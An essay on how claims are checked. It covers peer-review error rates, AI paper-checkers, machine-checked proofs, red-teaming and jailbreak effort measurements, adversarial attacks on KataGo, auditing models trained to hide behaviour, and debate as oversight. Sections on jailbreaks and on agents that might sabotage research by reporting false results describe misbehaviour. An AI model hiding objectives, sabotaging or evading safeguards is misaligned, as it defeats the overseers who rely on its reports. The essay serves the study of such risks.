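Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors for a while. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), one group attended a day-long workshop after reviewing the first paper, another received a self-study package and a third got no training. On the second paper, the trained groups found an average of 2.96 and 3.14 of the nine major errors, and the untrained group found 2.13. Six months later the difference was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which covers research up to April 2022, cites only one trial of whether training helps reviewers detect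 errors and rates the evidence as low-certainty.

These figures may understate what reviewers can do. The *BMJ* reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, and some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. On the second paper, 76% of the untrained reviewers correctly recommended rejection, although on average they found less than a quarter of the major errors. The missed errors still matter, because the authors can fix the two or three they hear about and send the paper to another journal.

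Adding reviewers helps, but not enough. If three reviewers each had a 29% chance of spotting any given error, together they would find 5.8 of the nine on average. They would find fewer if some errors were hard for everybody.

### What it costs to write, review and correct a paper

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that the *BMJ* reviewers spent a little under two hours on each paper. Reviewers who estimate their own time give higher figures. In *Scientific sinkhole*, LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2023) surveyed 308 reviewers, who reported a median of four hours for a first review and two for a revised version. In *Inside The Unjournal*, Reinstein (2025) reports a median of eight hours and a maximum of 32 at The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimate that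 reviewers worldwide spent over 100 million hours reviewing in 2020.

Writing a paper usually takes much longer than reviewing it. In an earlier survey, LeBlanc and colleagues found that just formatting a manuscript for a journal took a median of 14 hours. The research itself often takes months. So for an ordinary paper, the claimant does far more work than the refuters, which is the opposite of Brandolini's law.

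But four hours is not enough to repeat months of work, or even to check all of it. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) write that checking a dense mathematical proof line by line can take days. At STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, referees rarely check the submitted proofs in full.

Before publication, the authors bear the burden of proof. An editor can reject a paper because a reviewer finds it unconvincing, even if the reviewer hasn't shown that the result is false. Authors also have to answer objections that are wrong. In practice the burden is lighter than this suggests, because a reviewer who finds no mistake in four hours will often recommend publication.

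After publication the burden moves to the critics. The paper stays in the record until somebody shows that it is wrong and persuades the journal to act. In December 2010 *Science* published a paper online reporting that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could build arsenic into its DNA in place of phosphorus. The journal had received the paper three months earlier. Critics objected within days, but *Science* didn't publish the two studies that contradicted the result until July 2012, about 19 months after the paper appeared.

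*Science* did not retract the original paper until July 2025, more than 14 years after publishing it. The authors still defended their data, and the journal did not accuse them of fraud. The decisive evidence was already 13 years old, but the journal explained that it had widened its standards for retraction to cover papers whose experiments do not support their main conclusions. Critics therefore had to show less than before to justify a retraction.

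Smaller corrections are more common. According to *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial*, 24 of 127 articles about clinical trials had at least one published correction. These corrections covered 38 errors, six of them serious enough to affect a study's conclusions.

### AI systems that look for errors

Reviewers' limited time would matter less if AI models could find errors for them. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested this with SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best of the ten models they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error, or about 15 apparent false alarms for each match.

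The author has to answer each false alarm, so the second figure matters as much as the first. But it is probably too pessimistic, because Son and colleagues counted every report not on their list as false. They thought the papers were very unlikely to contain other errors.

A later audit makes that hard to believe. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built from OpenAI's GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. They checked 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes potentially substantive, meaning that the mistakes could change some results or mislead a reader. The people who built the checker also judged its reports, so the papers' original authors might have had answers to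 some of these points.

The checker also missed a lot. When Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in papers they had co-written, it found 60% of them.

Tests in 2026 gave higher detection rates. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the best system found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight fields. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the best system caught 71 of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers and also measured false alarms on clean copies. For each test that gives both detection and false-alarm rates, the table shows the system with the highest detection rate.

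| Test | Errors detected | Reports that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, ten fields | 21.1% of 91 | up to 93.9% |
| Bianchi and colleagues, AI papers | 60.0% of 90 | 16.8% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 70.6% of 177 | 2.8% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 81.1% of 180 | 13.0% |

The 2026 detection rates are more than twice those of the *BMJ* reviewers, but many of the *BMJ* errors concerned study design. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors that a reader could locate exactly, such as wrong signs, inconsistent numbers and misquoted sources. They also relied largely on AI models to decide which reports were false and did not count unclear cases as false alarms.

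The search itself is now cheap. Running the best model in Litvak's test cost about 30 cents a paper, while LeBlanc and colleagues value the time a person spends on a first review at $179.

Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, which are hard to find because the refuter has to know what ought to be there. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without it, a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked.

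Other errors go unnoticed because the refuter doesn't check the sources. In the astrophysics test, an AI agent called Claude Code could download the papers that a manuscript cited, but it never did. With detailed instructions, it found 26.7% of the citation errors. A system called Skepthical, which has to open the cited papers, found 46.7%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature.

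False objections to a paper's mathematics take the most work to dismiss. Zubeldia and colleagues found that 30% of the leading systems' mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their general objections. An author can dismiss a mistaken complaint about a typo at a glance, but may have to recheck a derivation to answer an objection to a proof.

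Searching harder for problems can make this worse. Jayaram and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. After ten runs, somebody has to read about 100 objections to find one that matters. Their system, Google's Paper Assistant Tool, divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, and merges and checks the results.

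The tool found 26 of the 29 mathematical errors (89.7%) in a subset of SPOT, and a single run of the model behind it found 55.2%. Comparing these results with SPOT's 21.1% overstates the improvement since 2025, because that figure covers every kind of error and was graded more strictly. With four attempts, o3 had already found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors. Jayaram and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this test. In a survey of authors who used the tool before submitting to STOC, 55.8% said its comments were mostly or entirely factual.

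Readers of AI reviews have similar complaints. Nguyen and colleagues put one system online and collected votes on its comments. Likes outnumbered dislikes 1.44 to 1, and most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

### More papers than reviewers can read

AI also makes papers easier to write. ICLR, a leading AI conference, received 7,304 submissions for 2024, 11,672 for 2025 and 19,809 for 2026, according to figures that Jayaram and colleagues cite. Hiemstra (2026) reported in a social media post that it received about 60,000 for 2027, more than in all its previous years combined. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that another conference, AAAI, received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about double the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people.

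Journals face the same pressure. Silverchair (2026), whose software many journals use to manage submissions, reports that submissions rose 33% in the first quarter of 2026. Editors send an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review, up from 2.3 in 2018.

Nobody knows how much of the growth is due to AI. NeurIPS, another AI conference, checked one category of its 2026 submissions with a program that looks for AI-generated text. The program flagged every passage in 273 of the 969 papers, which means it detected some AI-generated text throughout them, not that AI wrote every word.

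Some of the new submissions are easy to refute. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists ICLR submissions that can be refuted from their own text. One describes its results as "predicted placeholders" that the authors must replace before submission. Shah found these papers with an automated search and then read the matches, but does not conclude that AI wrote them. Refuting such a paper takes only a minute, but someone still has to open it, and there are 60,000 submissions.

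Even an accurate AI checker would create a lot of work at this scale. If it reported 4.7 mistakes in each of 60,000 papers and were right as often as Bianchi and colleagues' checker, it would produce about 280,000 objections. Roughly 47,000 of them would be false, and someone would have to check the objections to identify those.

Giving reviewers an AI assistant has so far changed little. ICML, a third AI conference, randomly assigned some of its reviewers either to avoid AI or to use it in limited ways. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports almost no effect on scores or decisions, although reviewers assigned to limited use wrote reviews that were 5.5–7% longer. The comparison is weakened by the fact that 22.5% of the reviewers who were supposed to avoid AI said in a later survey that they had used it.

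Conferences can instead help authors find their own mistakes. In September 2026 ICLR (2026) gave authors a week to run their papers through Google's tool, and reviewers were not shown the results. This moves part of the search for mistakes to the claimant, who knows the work best and can fix them before anyone has to argue about them. When ICML offered the tool, 35.4% of the authors who answered a survey said it had found a significant gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix.

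Authors who use such a tool may also make reviewing harder. Jayaram and colleagues warn that removing obvious mistakes can make a weak paper look stronger than it is. A reviewer can then no longer take sloppy algebra as a warning and has to look for deeper problems.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, claimants can take on the whole search for a faulty step. They write the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before it. The program rejects any proof with a gap, and the claimants have to fill the gap before a reviewer spends any time on the paper. If they can't, the claim fails without anybody having to refute it.

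A machine-checked proof removes the difficulty that makes obfuscated arguments work, because the computer checks every step instead of a sample. An author with such a proof can also ignore an AI reviewer's claim that one of the steps is invalid.

The reader still has to check that the formal statement means what the authors say it means. For example, to rely on the July 2026 Lean check of the Jacobian counterexample, a reader has to confirm that the formal version uses the right definition of the determinant, requires the determinant to be a non-zero constant, and concerns the right kind of numbers.

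The last condition is easy to overlook. The conjecture is about number systems such as the real or complex numbers. Mathematicians also use systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives zero. In the simplest of these, 1 + 1 = 0, so the map that sends *x* to *x* + *x*² has the derivative 1 + 2*x*, which is always 1 because 2 equals 0. For a map with one variable, the derivative is the Jacobian determinant, so this map meets the condition on the determinant. But it sends both 0 and 1 to 0, so it has no inverse.

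If the formal statement did not exclude such systems, this one-line example would refute it. Lean would accept the proof, and every step would be correct, but the proof would not refute the real conjecture. A reader looking for the missing condition has to read only a few lines instead of a whole proof, but must know the subject well enough to notice the omission. Lean also lets authors assume statements without proving them, so the reader should check the proof's assumptions, which a built-in command lists.

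The unit distance conjecture shows how much work machine-checked proofs could save. Nine mathematicians checked the argument, and its length would not have mattered to them if they had had a machine-checked proof. But somebody would first have had to write out every step, including those experts normally leave out.

Lean can't do the same for most scientific papers, because their conclusions depend on what happened in a laboratory or a clinic. Lean could check a calculation in the arsenic paper, but not whether the DNA samples were clean.

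## Red-teaming and whether one flaw is enough

Red-teaming is a paid search for failures in a system that its makers describe as safe. A company can't prove in Lean that its AI model will never help somebody plan a biological attack, but it can pay experts to try to make the model do so. The developer is the claimant and the red team is the refuter. The judge is whoever decides whether to release the system, perhaps a manager or an official who will read only a summary.

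Unlike a peer reviewer, a red team can run the system itself thousands of times. Anyone with access can usually confirm a failure with little effort by repeating the input that caused it. People argue more about what the failure refutes than about whether it happened.

### Three kinds of safety claim

A developer might make any of these claims:

- No input makes the system fail.
- Fewer than one in a thousand ordinary requests make it fail.
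- An expert needs at least 20 hours to find an input that makes it fail.

One failure refutes the first claim, because that claim is universal, but it hardly affects the second. If exactly one request in a thousand caused a failure, 3,000 random requests would produce three failures on average. A refuter would need about seven to cast serious doubt on the claim, because a system that just met the limit would produce seven or more only about 3% of the time. Whether one failure refutes the third claim depends on how long it took to find. An expert who finds one in five hours has refuted the claim. An expert who takes 30 hours has not refuted it, but has not proved it either, because someone else might be quicker.

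The first claim is no longer credible for the safeguards meant to stop AI models from helping with dangerous requests. A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many such requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 leading systems since 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested. Evaluators therefore publish figures on how much effort a jailbreak takes, and researchers who sketch safety arguments for future systems allow for a small share of errors.

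### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose testers send a system 3,000 requests, chosen at random from those its users make, and it handles all of them safely. If *p* is the chance that a random request causes a failure, the chance of *n* safe results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. If the rate were any higher, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

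Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one in a thousand. That may be too high, since a system that answers ten million requests a day could fail 10,000 times daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean trials.

The bound applies only if future requests resemble the test requests, but attackers choose theirs. Suppose one request in a billion makes the system fail. The chance that 3,000 random trials include that request is about three in a million, but an attacker who has found it can send it every time. Passing all 3,000 trials is therefore good evidence that the system rarely fails for ordinary users, but almost no evidence that it will withstand an attacker.

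### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. As far as anyone knows, enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years without exploiting the weaknesses described below. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers could see what KataGo would do in any position but could not inspect its inner workings.

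The first attacker used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original version. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per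 move, which takes over an hour even on expensive home hardware.

The attacker loses to amateurs at Go. Evidently, a refuter can expose a much stronger claimant if it has the time and access to look for one weakness. The search took 2,223 GPU-days, but using the result took much less computation. One of the authors, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

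KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two defenses of their own. One of their defenses consisted of nine rounds of training, in each of which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the attacker.

| Repair | Games won by earlier attacks | Games won by a new attack | Computing used for the new attack |
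|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passes | 0 of 1,000 | 95.7% | 14% of KataGo's training |
| Training on ring positions, up to May 2023 | 0 of 50 | 47% | 1,155 processor-days of retraining |
| More such training, up to December 2023 | none | 91% | 6% of the defender's training |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | a few percent | 81% | under 5% of the defender's training |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because KataGo searched more deeply in some tests than in others. The attack in the last row won 4% of games when KataGo examined eight times as many positions. Another attacker, trained with 26% as much computing as the defender, still won 42% of games against a much deeper search. The remaining repair gave KataGo a different type of neural network, and a retrained attacker beat the new program in 78% of games.

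Each repair stopped the attack it was designed for. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, but an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender hasn't repaired. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Their results don't show that a robust Go program is impossible, and people easily learn to avoid the ring trick once somebody explains it.

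A successful repair therefore gives a judge weak evidence that the system is safe. The old attack will fail, as it did in all 1,000 games, but the judge also needs to know whether a new attack trained against the repaired version succeeded.

### How many hours an expert needs

AISI reports the same kind of comparison for AI safeguards, measured in hours of expert time. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks that would extract answers about biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system, because the testers could use a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours for the second, because they had to develop a new method.

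The increase is about fortyfold, but it comes from two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that breaking safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer who says breaking its safeguards takes an expert many hours should therefore say which safeguards. AISI found that the time depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into defences.

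Later systems can still be broken. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the AISI team had recently taken about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking tips. In July the research organisation FAR.AI compared the cost to an attacker of reliably breaking the safeguards of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs varied more than a hundredfold. For two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

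Figures like these can easily mislead a judge. A developer needs to show that finding a failure takes *at least* a certain effort, but a red team that succeeds in seven hours shows that a team like that one needs *at most* seven hours. Even the $14,000 figure covers only the attacks that FAR.AI tried, and somebody with a better idea might spend less.

Also, only the first person to find a given weakness has to put in this effort. Once somebody publishes it, the next attacker may need only 10 minutes. A claim about how many hours an attack takes can therefore become false within a day, without any change to the system. The claim is still useful if the developer can notice and fix a new jailbreak before many people use it. That isn't possible for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't change the copies.

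### When a search finds nothing

To learn how far to trust an expert search that finds no flaws, researchers can plant flaws and count how many the refuter finds, as the medical journals did with their reviewers. *AuditBench* (Conmy and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to hidden behaviour in AI models. Researchers trained 56 language models to behave in some undesirable way and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigates each model with a set of tools.

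The agent's success varied greatly with how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. It did better on models taught the behaviour through synthetic documents than on models taught through demonstrations. Training the models more thoroughly not to confess also made the behaviour harder to find. Tools that worked well when tested alone often failed to help the agent. It did best with tools that only questioned the model, especially those that used other models to write varied questions. Tools for examining the model's inner workings helped only sometimes.

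Suppose a judge initially sees a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the auditors find 80% of planted objectives and never raise a false alarm, a clean audit lowers that chance to about 2%. If they find only 30%, it lowers the chance to about 7%, which hardly justifies the audit. A developer who might be hiding something could also have chosen the kind of training that auditors find hardest, so the average over 56 models may overstate how often auditors would catch that developer.

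A search that finds no flaws may be weak evidence that none exist, as happened with curl, a free program that transfers data and runs on billions of devices. On August 24, 2026, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos could find no more vulnerabilities in the code and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed none. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the security company AISLE then ran its own AI system and sent curl's maintainers 29 reports. Within days they had confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

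Fort works for AISLE, which sells this service and had an incentive to publicise a case where it outperformed its rivals. But curl's maintainers decided which reports were correct, and *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year.

The calculation behind the 3/*n* bound gives a similar answer if each trial is a whole search. Even if the two clean searches were a random sample of the searches capable teams might make, the 95% upper bound on the share that would find a flaw would be 78%. Ten clean searches would lower it to 26%. Few developers pay for ten independent searches, and searches by teams that use similar tools are not independent.

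### When the refuters are wrong

Curl also paid outsiders to look for flaws, offering a bounty for each confirmed vulnerability from April 2019 until January 31, 2026. It paid over $100,000 in total for 87 vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg explains that more than 15% of reports were genuine in earlier years, but less than 5% were from 2025 onward. Many reports were AI-generated and described problems that did not exist.

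Checking the reports took a lot of time. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours each, or up to 12 hours in total. Some of the volunteers had only three hours a week for curl. At these rates, when one report in 20 was genuine, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for every real vulnerability. (The true figure was probably nearer the lower end, since the worst reports take only a few minutes to dismiss. Long, plausible ones take the most time.)

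The bounty paid reporters for valid findings and barely penalized them for invalid ones. People suggested that curl charge a fee for each report, which would have shifted some of the burden back to the refuter. Stenberg thought that handling payments from many countries would create more work and that a fee would also deter people with real findings, and curl stopped paying bounties instead.

False reports then nearly disappeared. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, while reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him that they were seeing the same thing, so better AI tools probably explain more of the improvement than the end of the bounty does.

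Accurate reports turned out to be a heavier burden than false ones. In *“ignore the slop”* (Stenberg, 2026), written in October, Stenberg calls high volume combined with high quality a much harder challenge. Curl averaged about two reports a week in mid-2025, while *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* describes several days with about ten new reports each. In slides from the same month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg says each issue takes hours to days of work and better reports take longer. AI tools have made one part of the judge's work easier, because they often produce a working demonstration of the problem.

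The curl maintainers now share the work of checking all but the more serious vulnerability reports, which stay private. Since October 26, the policy in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) has required people to post reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them.

In early November Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers' verdicts appear in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026):

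| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Of the 45 reports, 41 refuted the claim that curl has no bugs, and none refuted the claim that it has no serious vulnerabilities. The maintainers had recently tightened their definition of a vulnerability, so a few of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Two weeks after the reports arrived, eleven of the problems still needed fixing.

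### Making the developer defend each step

Red-teaming puts most of the burden on the refuter, because a system that survives the search for flaws usually goes ahead. A safety case puts most of the burden on the defender, who must give a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Several AI companies have committed to producing safety cases or similar documents for future systems whose capabilities pass certain thresholds.

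Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what one might look like for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would train the agent through debate, using a protocol such as prover-estimator debate, and would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
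2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays below a set limit while the agent is in use, because its training continues.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second and third claims are about rates, so one wrong answer doesn't refute them. The fourth determines whether a rate is good enough. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about the remaining errors, including that the agent may coordinate them. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% are bad. The expected ten bad actions are tolerable if serious sabotage would take at least 50, but a 0.1% error rate offers little protection if a single action could do it.

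The setting is therefore part of the argument. In the sketch, the agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends out a research paper, and the developer resets the data centre. A checking version of the model debates the paper several times. The developer uses the paper only if it passes every time, so one successful objection is enough to reject it.

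If a red team can't think of an attack, it has nothing to report, which benefits the developer. In a safety case, however, a step without evidence counts against the developer. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case has several such steps. Its first claim, for example, requires evidence that the agent is not deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward, and they don't yet know how to get that evidence robustly. They also have no evidence yet that small errors won't change the result of a whole debate. They conclude that nobody can currently make a strong argument from the sketch.

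Four steps also leave more room for doubt than they may seem to. If each step had a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all four were correct would be only 66%. A judge with little time may check the step that is easiest to follow and miss the weakest one.

Safety cases don't replace red-teaming either. To support their second claim, Buhl and colleagues list three ways in which even a complete debate, with every argument followed to its end, might reach false conclusions. The developer must also show that there are no others, and Buhl and colleagues propose using evidence of enough red-teaming to do this. Red-teamers don't pick their attacks at random, so a judge can't use the 3/*n* bound to decide how much is enough, and would have to ask how often the same team finds flaws of this kind when somebody has planted them.

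## Whether judges recognise a real refutation

AI debate can work only if the judge decides correctly once the two sides narrow their dispute to one small point. The proof that a judge needs to read only a few dozen bits, for example, assumes that the judge makes no mistakes about them. Real judges may reject a valid refutation or accept a false one.

### Chess advice from two liars and an honest player

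In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed training some AI systems to give a chess player good advice and others to make the player lose. The player would not know which kind was giving the advice. In 2023 a few chess players tried a version with human advisers and called it deception chess.

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which a weak player called Alex faced a somewhat stronger computer program. Alex had three advisers who were stronger still, but two of them secretly wanted Alex to lose. All four discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours.

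Alex won, but afterwards thought one of the liars was 70% likely to be the honest adviser. Alex had focused on comparing the suggested moves, which was easier than coming up with good ones, and had not tried to test the advisers.

On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an active queen move. One of the liars, aphyer, also thought it was the best move, so he argued against it by inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex played a more cautious move and trusted aphyer more from then on. Computer analysis later showed that Black really could have trapped the queen, so Alex had accepted a correct refutation from someone who believed it was false.

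On move 30 Zane recommended a pawn sacrifice that led to a simple win, but it looked suspicious and Alex, who was winning anyway, chose another move. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should avoid suggesting moves that are right but look wrong.

A correct warning failed with much worse consequences in the second game. The player was a beginner, and the advisers were rated about 1900. One of the liars suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, and he needed only one move to refute it, because White's queen could then take Black's. But the beginner was running out of time, captured the rook at once and lost. The wide gap in skill had also made it hard to discuss specific moves more than one or two turns ahead, so the advisers fell back on general principles, which made it harder for the honest one to justify his suggestions.

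Two games are too few to show how often judges make such mistakes. In the first, the liars also gave mostly good advice to win Alex's trust, and the computer opponent collapsed before aphyer could exploit that trust.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran a much larger test with AI judges, using 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A strong model, the claimant, answered each problem, and a second copy of it, the refuter, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge read only the claimant's defence of its answer.

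Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had already found that debate beat consultancy when they assigned the consultant a side at random. Random assignment makes consultancy look bad, because the judge's only adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues instead let the claimant defend the answer it had reached.

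Their measure, macro-F1, prevents a judge from scoring well by always giving the same verdict. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who accepts all of them is right 70% of the time but never catches a mistake. The F1 score for correct answers is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are correct (70%) and the share of correct answers that are accepted (100%), which is 82%. The F1 score for wrong answers is zero, because the judge found none of them. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, 41%. A judge who accepts 60 of the 70 correct answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 76%.

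The table gives the gain from debate over consultancy, in percentage points of macro-F1. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain (95% interval) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
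| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

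Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The debaters must be better at checking answers than at solving problems, and the refuter must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who has seen only the answer. All the debaters met the first condition, but in the two pairings that gained nothing from debate, the refuter was no better than the judge.

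The judge must also treat the criticism as a claim to check. The two judges that gained nothing often just summarised what each side had said, and they checked less themselves once a refuter had spoken. Since both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more.

### A refutation checked and a refutation ignored

Elasky and colleagues describe a problem in which a program must build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. A node's subtree consists of the node itself and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root, because the root's subtree then has size *n* and each of the others has size 1. The claimant's program wrongly treated any total of at least *n* as possible.

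Without a refuter, the judge tried the sample cases and an easy one, drew up a table of checks and accepted the program. When a refuter pointed out the true minimum and gave a case the program failed, the judge worked out the minimum for itself, found that three nodes need a total of at least 5, not 3, and rejected the program.

Another program was wrong only when *n* was zero, and the refuter pointed this out. This judge also drew up a table, but filled it in as if the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not. The judge then confidently rejected a true refutation that it could have confirmed by reading a few lines of code.

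*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes checks that let a false claim pass from checks that the judge carries out wrongly. A refuter can help with a weak check by suggesting a better one, as with the tree, but this doesn't help a judge who misreads the program.

In the three successful pairings, the speeches after the refuter's opening added nothing measurable, and removing them all left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged. For tasks like these, a judge with little time can apparently read the answer and one criticism and skip the rest.

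### How much of the gain depends on the judge

The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen models is partly due to the instructions. The main prompt told the judge to distrust the claimant's defence and work through an example. When Elasky and colleagues removed this advice, the judge did better under consultancy and about the same under debate, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. They also found that when the judge overruled two debaters who both thought the answer was correct, it had often invented a counterexample, sometimes through an arithmetic mistake. Telling a weak judge to be sceptical can apparently lead it to produce false refutations.

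The refuter helps less when the judge is stronger. With the original prompt and a judge as strong as the debaters, the refuter's gain was 3.3 points. A second consultant was not an effective substitute for a refuter. The larger Qwen judge did no better with two consultants than with one, and the smaller Qwen judge did worse.

The experiment provides much less evidence on whether judges can reject a persuasive false refutation. The refuter could agree with the claimant and had no reason to mislead. When it made a mistake, it had usually accepted a wrong answer rather than invented an objection. In the successful pairings, the judges scored within three points of the refuter, so a judge that copied the refuter's verdict would have done about as well.

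### People who start with the wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one debater in every debate a false statement to defend. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements on each, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the first statement was that US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the second was that it only supported exploratory research. Somebody who thinks that such aircraft never existed will probably pick the second statement, which is false.

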